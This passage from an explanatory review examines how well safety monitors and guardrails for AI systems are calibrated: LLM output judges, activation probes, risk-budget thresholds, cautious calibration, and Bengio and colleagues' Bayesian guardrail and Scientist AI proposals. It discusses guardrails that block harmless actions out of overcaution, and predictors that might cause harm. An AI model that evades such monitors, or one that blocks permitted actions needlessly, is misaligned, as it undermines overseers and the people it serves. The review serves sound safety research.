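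When the true risk is 0.01, a monitor that matched the target perfectly would report 0.067, nearly seven times the true risk. An operator who halts whenever the reported risk is above 0.02 would halt every answer, including those with no risk. In practice the judge's errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across answers, since a plain refusal is easier to judge than a half-helpful answer. But an expected calibration error of 0.025 against the judge's labels doesn't mean that the reported risk is accurate to within 0.025, and the judge's false alarms matter most when the true risk is small.

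The "true" risks depend heavily on the choice of judge, and the same openings would have had much higher ones with GPT-5. It recognized 99.6 percent of the answers labeled unsafe in the data set but also flagged 41.4 percent of those labeled safe. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro flagged similar shares of the answers labeled safe. Huang and colleagues treat this as evidence that CalibEval is the better judge, but it could also mean that the large models apply a stricter policy than the annotators did.

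The test and training requests come from the same three sources, but no request appears in both sets. All the training requests are harmful, unlike most requests to a public chatbot. ProbGuard also reduced the success rate of each of six kinds of jailbreak to at most 1 percent after ten tokens. This result is useful but is not evidence of calibration, because a monitor that halted every answer would have done even better on that test.

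### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Monitors can use less compute by reusing the activations that a language model already produces while reading a conversation. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Many such conversations are proper, so a high score is a reason to check the conversation more closely, not a sign that the model or the user has done anything wrong.

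The probes ranked conversations well, with an average AUC above 0.91 on six data sets that differed from the training data, but they were less well calibrated. Their calibration curves were mostly above the diagonal, so conversations were high-stakes more often than the probes' scores implied. Calibration was especially poor on two data sets, one about mental health and one of conversations between doctors and patients. The doctor-patient data set has only 86 test cases, so chance may explain much of the calibration error there.

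GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data. McKenzie and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand and found substantial agreement, sometimes more than between two human annotators. They acknowledge that the probes may still have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes". The curves therefore show only that the probes understated the stakes relative to GPT-4o's labels.

The choice of test cases also limits what we can learn from the curves. GPT-4o rated each conversation from 1 to 10, and McKenzie and colleagues removed those rated 4 to 7 and those where its confidence was low. A probability near 0.5 would be most appropriate for these removed conversations. The researchers then balanced each set so that half the conversations were high-stakes.

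Because their probes were not well calibrated, McKenzie and colleagues used a larger model to recheck the conversations with scores closest to the median, rather than those closest to 0.5. Their dataset was balanced, so the median roughly separated the high-stakes conversations from the low-stakes ones. If only 1 percent of conversations were high-stakes, the median would lie among ordinary ones, and the larger model would recheck conversations that were never in doubt. McKenzie and colleagues say they wouldn't recommend this rule for real use.

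Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the new setting to the training improved the probes' AUC, which measures ranking and not calibration.

### Keeping the risk within a budget

An operator may care less about each probability than about how many unsafe requests get through. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) studies the share of unsafe cases among those a system allows. System One models return a score between 0 and 1 instead of text, and their makers advertise the scores as calibrated probabilities of any event the user specifies.

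If the scores are calibrated, an operator who allows only requests with a reported risk below 0.15 knows that at most 15 percent of the allowed requests are unsafe. In general, the unsafe share among allowed requests equals

(average reported risk) + (average of true risk − reported risk),

with both averages taken over the allowed requests only. For monitor B, the 600 episodes with a reported risk of 0.01 have a true risk of 0.03, so the sum is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. Errors among the blocked requests don't matter here, and errors among the allowed ones can cancel out. The overall ECE mixes all of these together.

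Messoudi and Mansar tested nine scoring systems, seven or eight on each data set. Two data sets contained moderation requests, one contained attempts to hijack a model through its input, one contained recorded actions by AI agents, and two were document-search tasks, where the event to avoid was discarding a relevant document. The same system's calibration varied widely between data sets. Jev, the first System One model, had an ECE of 0.034 on one moderation set, 0.183 on the other, and 0.290 on a search task.

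They compared three ways to choose the threshold for risk budgets from 5 to 50 percent. The naive rule sets the threshold equal to the budget, on the assumption that the scores are calibrated. The empirical rule picks the most permissive threshold that met the budget on held-out cases. Learn Then Test also uses held-out cases but requires statistical evidence that a threshold meets the budget. Suppose a threshold would have allowed N held-out cases, of which K were unsafe. It passes if, with a true risk equal to the budget, the probability of K or fewer unsafe cases among the N would be at most 10 percent. The procedure tests thresholds in a fixed order, stops at the first failure and uses the most permissive one that passed.

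| Rule | Thresholds tested | Over budget | Average excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.09 |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.17 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.10 |

The empirical rule went over budget most often. It chooses a threshold that only just met the budget on one sample, so it should go over on about half of new samples, usually by a little. The naive rule went over by much more. On one moderation set with a budget of 15 percent, 60.9 percent of the requests it accepted were unsafe. It could also be too strict. With Jev on the other moderation set, it accepted 68.7 percent of the harmless requests, while Learn Then Test accepted 96.8 percent and stayed within the budget.

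Learn Then Test often found no acceptable threshold, and when that happens the system has to block everything. With a budget of 5 percent, it found a threshold in only 10 of 47 combinations of system and data set. At a budget of 15 percent, retraining a small model on about 10,000 examples increased the number of data sets with an acceptable threshold from one of six to all six.

The test sets again contain far more unsafe cases than most services would see, with 44 to 67 percent unsafe in the moderation and safety tasks. If 1 percent of requests were unsafe, a system that allowed everything would meet every budget in the study. A budget of 0.1 percent would then be more meaningful, but to pass the test at that level, a threshold would have to allow about 2,300 held-out requests, none of them unsafe.

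## Should a safety predictor lean towards caution?

If a monitor overstates safety, someone may get hurt, which is worse than a machine stopping unnecessarily because the monitor understated it. This is a reason for a safety predictor to report a little less than its best estimate. The main objection is that the threshold rule already accounts for this difference in harm, so lowering the estimate as well counts it twice.

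### Counting the costs twice

Suppose again that a failure is 50 times as bad as a halt, so the operator proceeds only on reports above 0.98. If a failure were only twice as bad, the threshold would be 0.50. A developer who lowers the reports because failures are so bad in effect raises the threshold a second time, without telling the operator.

The weighted Platt scaling that Ruchkin and colleagues tried on their robot monitors shows how large the effect can be. Their weight of 0.8 cuts the reported odds of safety to a quarter of the true odds. A reported probability above 0.98 therefore requires true odds above 4 × 49 = 196, or a true probability above about 0.995, so the operator acts as if a failure were 197 times as bad as a halt.

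This scaling would turn monitor A's calibrated reports of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.50 into 0.96, 0.69 and 0.20. The operator would halt all 1,000 episodes, and his loss would rise from 700 to 1,000. If a failure added only 5 to his loss, he would needlessly halt the 300 episodes at 0.90, and his loss would rise from 280 to 430. Anyone budgeting for repairs would expect 196 failures instead of 86. A user who knows about the scaling can multiply the odds by four to recover the calibrated estimate, but then the scaling serves no purpose.

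Uncertainty about the true probability doesn't by itself justify going below the best estimate, though it is the usual argument for doing so. Suppose the operator thinks the true frequency of safe endings is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.95. The expected loss from proceeding is 0.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, which averages 1.5. A known frequency of 0.97 would give the same expected loss, because the loss is linear in the probability and so depends only on the average. The operator should therefore use 0.97, without lowering it further for caution.

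Some arguments that seem to favour caution actually favour a better estimate. If all 100 held-out cases end safely, isotonic regression gives a probability of safety of 1, but someone who initially considered every frequency of safe endings equally likely would give 101/102, or about 0.99.

Small errors in either direction can also do equal harm. If the operator reads 0.99 when the truth is 0.97, he proceeds at an expected cost of 1.5 instead of halting at a cost of 1. If he reads 0.97 when the truth is 0.99, he halts at a cost of 1 instead of proceeding at an expected cost of 0.5. Either error adds 0.5 to his expected cost. Large errors can do unequal harm, because a needless halt adds at most 1, while a mistaken decision to proceed can add up to 49.

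### When an error of 0.01 matters

The case for caution looks stronger when the size of the risk depends on the estimate. Allikivi, Järve and Kull (2024), in *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification*, imagine a car that drives faster the more certain it is that the road is clear. They represent its speed by a risk level ξ. The car gains ξ if the road is clear and loses ξ^l if it isn't, where l sets how quickly accidents get worse with speed. If the road is clear with probability c, the expected outcome is

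cξ − (1 − c)ξ^l.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best risk level,

ξ = [c / (l(1 − c))]^(1/(l − 1)).

With l = 2, this is half the odds that the road is clear. Moving the estimate from 0.98 to 0.99 therefore roughly doubles the risk level. If the true probability is 0.98, the expected outcomes are:

| Estimate used | Risk level chosen | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 16.2 | 10.6 |
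| 0.98 | 24.5 | 12.0 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | −0.5 |

An estimate that is 0.01 too low loses about a tenth of the best outcome, while one that is 0.01 too high loses all of it.

This comparison holds the true probability fixed and varies the estimate, but for the car the estimate is fixed at 0.99 and the true probability is unknown. Suppose half the roads with this estimate have a true probability of 0.98 and the rest are certain to be clear, so the estimate is calibrated. The car's outcomes average 24.5 if it acts on 0.99, but only 18.3 if it lowers the estimate to 0.98. Lowering a calibrated estimate makes the average worse even here.

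Shading estimates towards caution helps when they are noisy. If every road has a true probability of 0.98 and the car estimates 0.97 for half of them and 0.99 for the other half, its outcomes average 5.1. Subtracting 0.01 from every estimate raises the average to 10.4. Recalibrating both estimates to 0.98 raises it to 12.0, so shading is only a substitute for recalibration when the developer lacks the data to recalibrate.

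The remaining argument for caution is about who suffers the bad outcomes. In the calibrated example, shading raises the expected outcome on the more dangerous roads from −0.5 to 12.0 but lowers it on the safe ones. Allikivi and colleagues say they want an acceptable outcome for every group of cases with the same score, even if the average is lower. This aim is reasonable if the groups are different people, or if one site might consist almost entirely of the dangerous roads.

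### A lower bound from past cases

Their method, called cautious calibration, replaces each estimate with a lower bound:

1. Sort the held-out cases by the predictor's score.
2. For each case, take a window of 2,000 cases that ends with it, so that none of the others has a higher score.
3. Count the safe endings in the window. Find the largest probability of safety at which a count this high would have at most a 1 percent chance.
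4. Report that probability for the case.

For example, if 999 cases in a window of 1,000 end safely, the report is about 0.993.

Like isotonic regression, the method assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of safety. Under this assumption, the other cases in the window are no more likely to be safe than the case itself, so including them can only make the bound more cautious. A single bound for a whole bin, however, can be too high for the lowest-scoring cases in the bin.

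Allikivi and colleagues tested the method on 50,000 simulated sets of 10,000 cases, with true probabilities between 0.9 and 1. In each set they checked one random case:

| Method | Checks in which it overstated safety |
|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 55.3% |
| Platt scaling | 50.4% |
| One lower bound per isotonic bin | 2.0% |
| Cautious calibration | 0.2% |

After a further adjustment that could only lower the reports, more than 99 percent of the sets contained no overstatements. In a few unlucky sets, however, up to 17 percent of the reports were too high. As expected, caution also lowered the average outcome.

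The loss from this kind of caution shrinks as data accumulate, unlike the loss from dividing the odds by four. Monitor A's record of 6 failures in 600 episodes gives a 99 percent lower bound of 0.976. An operator who relied on this bound with a threshold of 0.98 would halt all 600 episodes and lose 300 more than necessary. With 60 failures in 6,000 episodes, the bound would be 0.987, and the operator would let the episodes run.

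But the window limits how high a report can be. Even if all 2,000 cases end safely, the bound is only 0.9977, so an operator for whom a failure is 500 times as bad as a halt would never proceed. The bound also accounts only for sampling error. Monitor A's 0.976 comes from a dry floor, but the true frequency on the wet floor is 0.97.

### Checks that reject only overconfidence

A developer can also leave the estimates alone and be cautious when deciding whether to approve a predictor. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) describes pass/fail tests that reject a predictor only for overconfidence. The tests apply to forecasts of continuous quantities, such as a robot's distance from a cliff edge. A predictor that gives 95 percent intervals fails if too few outcomes land inside them, but not if too many do.

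The same idea works for probabilities of safety. If reports of 0.99 are accurate, we expect 6 failures among 600 episodes with that report, and there is less than a 5 percent chance of 11 or more. Monitor A passes with 6 failures, and monitor B fails with 18.

Passing such a test can be very weak evidence that a predictor is acceptable. If monitor B had reported 0.99 for only 100 episodes, it would fail the test with 4 or more failures, and it would pass about 65 percent of the time. With a one-sided test, the predictor is treated as acceptable until the data prove otherwise, whereas cautious calibration keeps the report low until the data justify a higher one.

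Valentin also recommends a tolerance, because with enough data a test will reject any imperfect model. The suggested values of 0.01 to 0.05 suit intervals but are too loose for rare failures. With a tolerance of 0.01, a predictor can report a 0.99 probability of safety when the risk is 0.02, and monitor B passes despite its 18 failures.

One of the tests can pass a forecaster whose average prediction is wrong. It finds the percentile U at which each outcome falls in its forecast distribution and computes

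V = |2U − 1|,

which is 0 at the median and 1 at either extreme. If the forecasts are calibrated, V is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The forecaster fails if, for some λ, the share of outcomes with V ≤ λ falls short of λ by more than √(ln(1/α)/(2N)). Here N is the number of cases and α is the accepted chance of failing a good forecaster. With 365 cases and α = 0.05, the allowed shortfall is 0.064.

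Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the error, so the test does not distinguish a robot that is closer to the cliff than predicted from one that is farther away. Valentin calls the test "effectively blind to bias" and considers this desirable when only the stated uncertainty matters for certification.

That description fits small biases better than large ones. Suppose the forecasts are normal distributions of the right width, but every predicted distance is too large by a quarter of a standard deviation. The shortfall is then at most 0.015, which a test on 365 cases will rarely detect. If the predictions are too large by a full standard deviation, the shortfall reaches 0.21 and the forecaster fails. But the suggested remedy for failing is to widen the forecasts. If the developer widens these by two-thirds, they pass at every level, even though the predicted distances to the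 edge are still too large on average. Wider forecasts protect the robot only if its planner allows for the near end of the interval. A separate test of U would reveal the bias.

### The most dangerous plausible theory

Past frequencies are little help in estimating the risk of a kind of accident that has never happened. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, instead derive the risk of an action from competing theories of how the world works. Each theory gives a probability of harm, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each theory given the data so far, called its posterior. The usual estimate averages the harm probabilities, weighted by the posteriors. But their guardrail uses the highest harm probability among the theories that remain plausible, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit.

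To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Consider three theories about one action:

| Posterior probability of theory | Probability of harm under theory |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.001 |
| 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 |

The average risk is 0.011. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps the top two theories and uses a risk of 0.03. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three and uses 0.40. If the limit is 0.02, an operator who relies on the average allows the action, while the guardrail blocks it at either value of α.

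The guarantee depends on the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the kept theories,

at every step and for every action.

The proof uses 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. When the true theory generates the data, this quantity never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, which is more than α. In that case, the guardrail always keeps the true theory, because the combined posterior of any set of theories is at most 1. The highest harm probability among the kept theories is then at least as high as the true harm probability.

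The proof requires that one theory on a countable list is exactly right, that its prior is above zero, and that the guardrail can compute the posteriors. It doesn't require independent observations, but if they are independent and the theories are distinct, a simpler rule also works eventually. This rule picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, any theory with an equal or larger product must have at least as high a harm probability. The theorem gives no estimate of how much data this takes.

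### Deaths and rewards in the bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, in this case ten. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards. The bandit exploded and ended the episode if a reward exceeded a threshold, so the agent's goal conflicted with its safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

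When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions, and deaths were frequent. Reward rose as the guardrail accepted more risk, until early deaths began to reduce it. At middle values, the guardrail performed much like one that used the average risk, and was sometimes worse on both deaths and reward. The experiment therefore shows no clear advantage to using the most dangerous plausible theory instead of the average.

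A 95 percent guarantee in this experiment would require α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The guardrail blocks nearly everything when α is that small. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because a theory can fit all the data and still treat a harmless action as dangerous.

For large α, the guardrail overestimated risk more often than the theory guaranteed, but the overestimates came from less dangerous actions. It usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true harm probability of 0.5. An operator should therefore check how often a bound fails on dangerous actions as well as how often it fails overall.

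Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths with a risk limit of 0.1 per action, because 25 actions at that risk give a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion. Keeping the total risk to 5 percent would require a limit of about 0.002 per action.

### From the guardrail to a disinterested predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the guardrail part of a larger proposal called Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause various harms, and block the action if that probability exceeded people's risk tolerance. The paper appeals to the precautionary principle, which calls for restraint when a possible harm is extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown.

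The proposal argues without equations and proves no bound. It assumes that developers can train such a system without it acquiring goals, and that more computing power will bring the system's answers closer to the correct posterior probabilities. The precautionary argument supports building safeguards before taking the risk, but it doesn't determine how far any particular estimate should lean towards caution.

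In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the theory of the predictor. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which averages over theories instead of taking the most dangerous one. Caution comes from a guardrail around the predictor. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above what they would be if the predictor stayed silent. This resembles applying a separate threshold to a calibrated estimate.

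Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause serious harm even behind the guardrail:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Training loss measures how far a predictor is from the target. Suppose predictors are chosen at random, as they are before training. R is the largest share of them that is dangerous at any level of loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most R times C, or 1 in 10,000.

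Bengio and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that both factors are small. They reason that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that nothing in training favours predictors that make them. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures harm by the posterior, so it can't help if the data contain no evidence of the hazard. The paper sets out requirements for such a system but not a complete method for preparing the data.

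They also prove that the predictor becomes "epistemically cautious", which means that it avoids overconfidence about safety and danger alike, not that it leans towards predicting danger. With their parameter ρ set to 0.02, the predictor fails this condition if it reports more than 0.99 when the posterior is below 0.98, or less than 0.01 when the posterior is above 0.02. The proof assumes that the predictor's reports converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will be asked. Every failure requires a gap of more than 0.01 between the report and the posterior, so failures must become rare. Rare questions can still get overconfident answers, and they may include the questions that matter most for safety.

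### Lower cost without lower risk

Even a perfectly calibrated estimate can't reduce a risk that the decision rule ignores. In *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, Preciado (2026) simulated a controller that plans six moves ahead to hold a position in one of two possible winds. A forecaster gave the probability of one of the winds. The controller scored plans on distance from the target, speed and effort, but not on whether the position crossed a safety limit.

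The original forecasts were calibrated, but their errors were related to how strongly the cost of the chosen plan depended on the wind. Preciado used 10,000 simulated episodes to fit a correction that would remove this relationship. On new episodes, the corrected forecasts lowered the expected cost by 0.119 percent but raised the risk of crossing the limit from 5.615 to 5.880 percent.

The rise in risk came from one fit of the correction and did not persist when Preciado refitted it on 200 new sets of episodes. The cost fell in every refit, while the risk rose in 115, fell in 84 and stayed the same in one, with an average rise of only 0.016 points. Planning with the true wind probabilities gave the lowest possible expected cost, but the risk was 0.020 points higher than with the original forecasts. Better forecasts had no consistent effect on safety because the controller was not designed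 to reduce risk.

Preciado also tested a plan that minimizes the cost in whichever wind is worse. It cut the risk from 5.6 to 4.2 percent but raised the expected cost by 11 percent. The controller would choose the same plan if it replaced the probability of each wind with a suitably pessimistic weight, so biasing a forecast towards caution can make a system safer. But a designer who wants to avoid crossing the limit can add a penalty for crossing it to the cost, or cap the probability of crossing it, without distorting the wind forecast.

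### Reporting two numbers

A predictor can report a calibrated estimate together with an upper bound on the risk. Monitor A would report a risk of 0.01, with a 99 percent upper bound of 0.024. If it reported only a shaded safety probability of 0.976, the operator couldn't tell it apart from a monitor with a very long record and a well-measured risk of 0.024. With monitor A, he should consider gathering more data, perhaps on a test track, because the risk may well be low enough. With the other monitor, more data won't help, so he has to make the robot safer or halt it.

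Reporting both an estimate and a bound works better when several people use the predictor, when the stakes may change, or when someone needs to add up expected failures. The estimate belongs in the threshold rule and in budgets. The bound can serve as a separate veto, so that the operator proceeds only if the estimate passes the threshold and the bound is below a fixed limit.

That limit has to represent something the cost ratio leaves out, such as a legal maximum or a rate of accidents that would bankrupt the company. If the operator sets it to 0.02 because a failure is 50 times as bad as a halt, he will halt monitor A's 600 best episodes, as he would with the shaded report.

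A single cautious number makes more sense when a program accepts only one input, serves one purpose, and takes much larger risks as the estimate approaches 1, as the car does. It is also easier to justify when the record is short and a bad outcome is irreversible. Even then, the developer should keep the calibrated estimate and the counts behind it for users who face different consequences, because caution can add a large calibration error, as squaring the reports did for the underwater vehicle.
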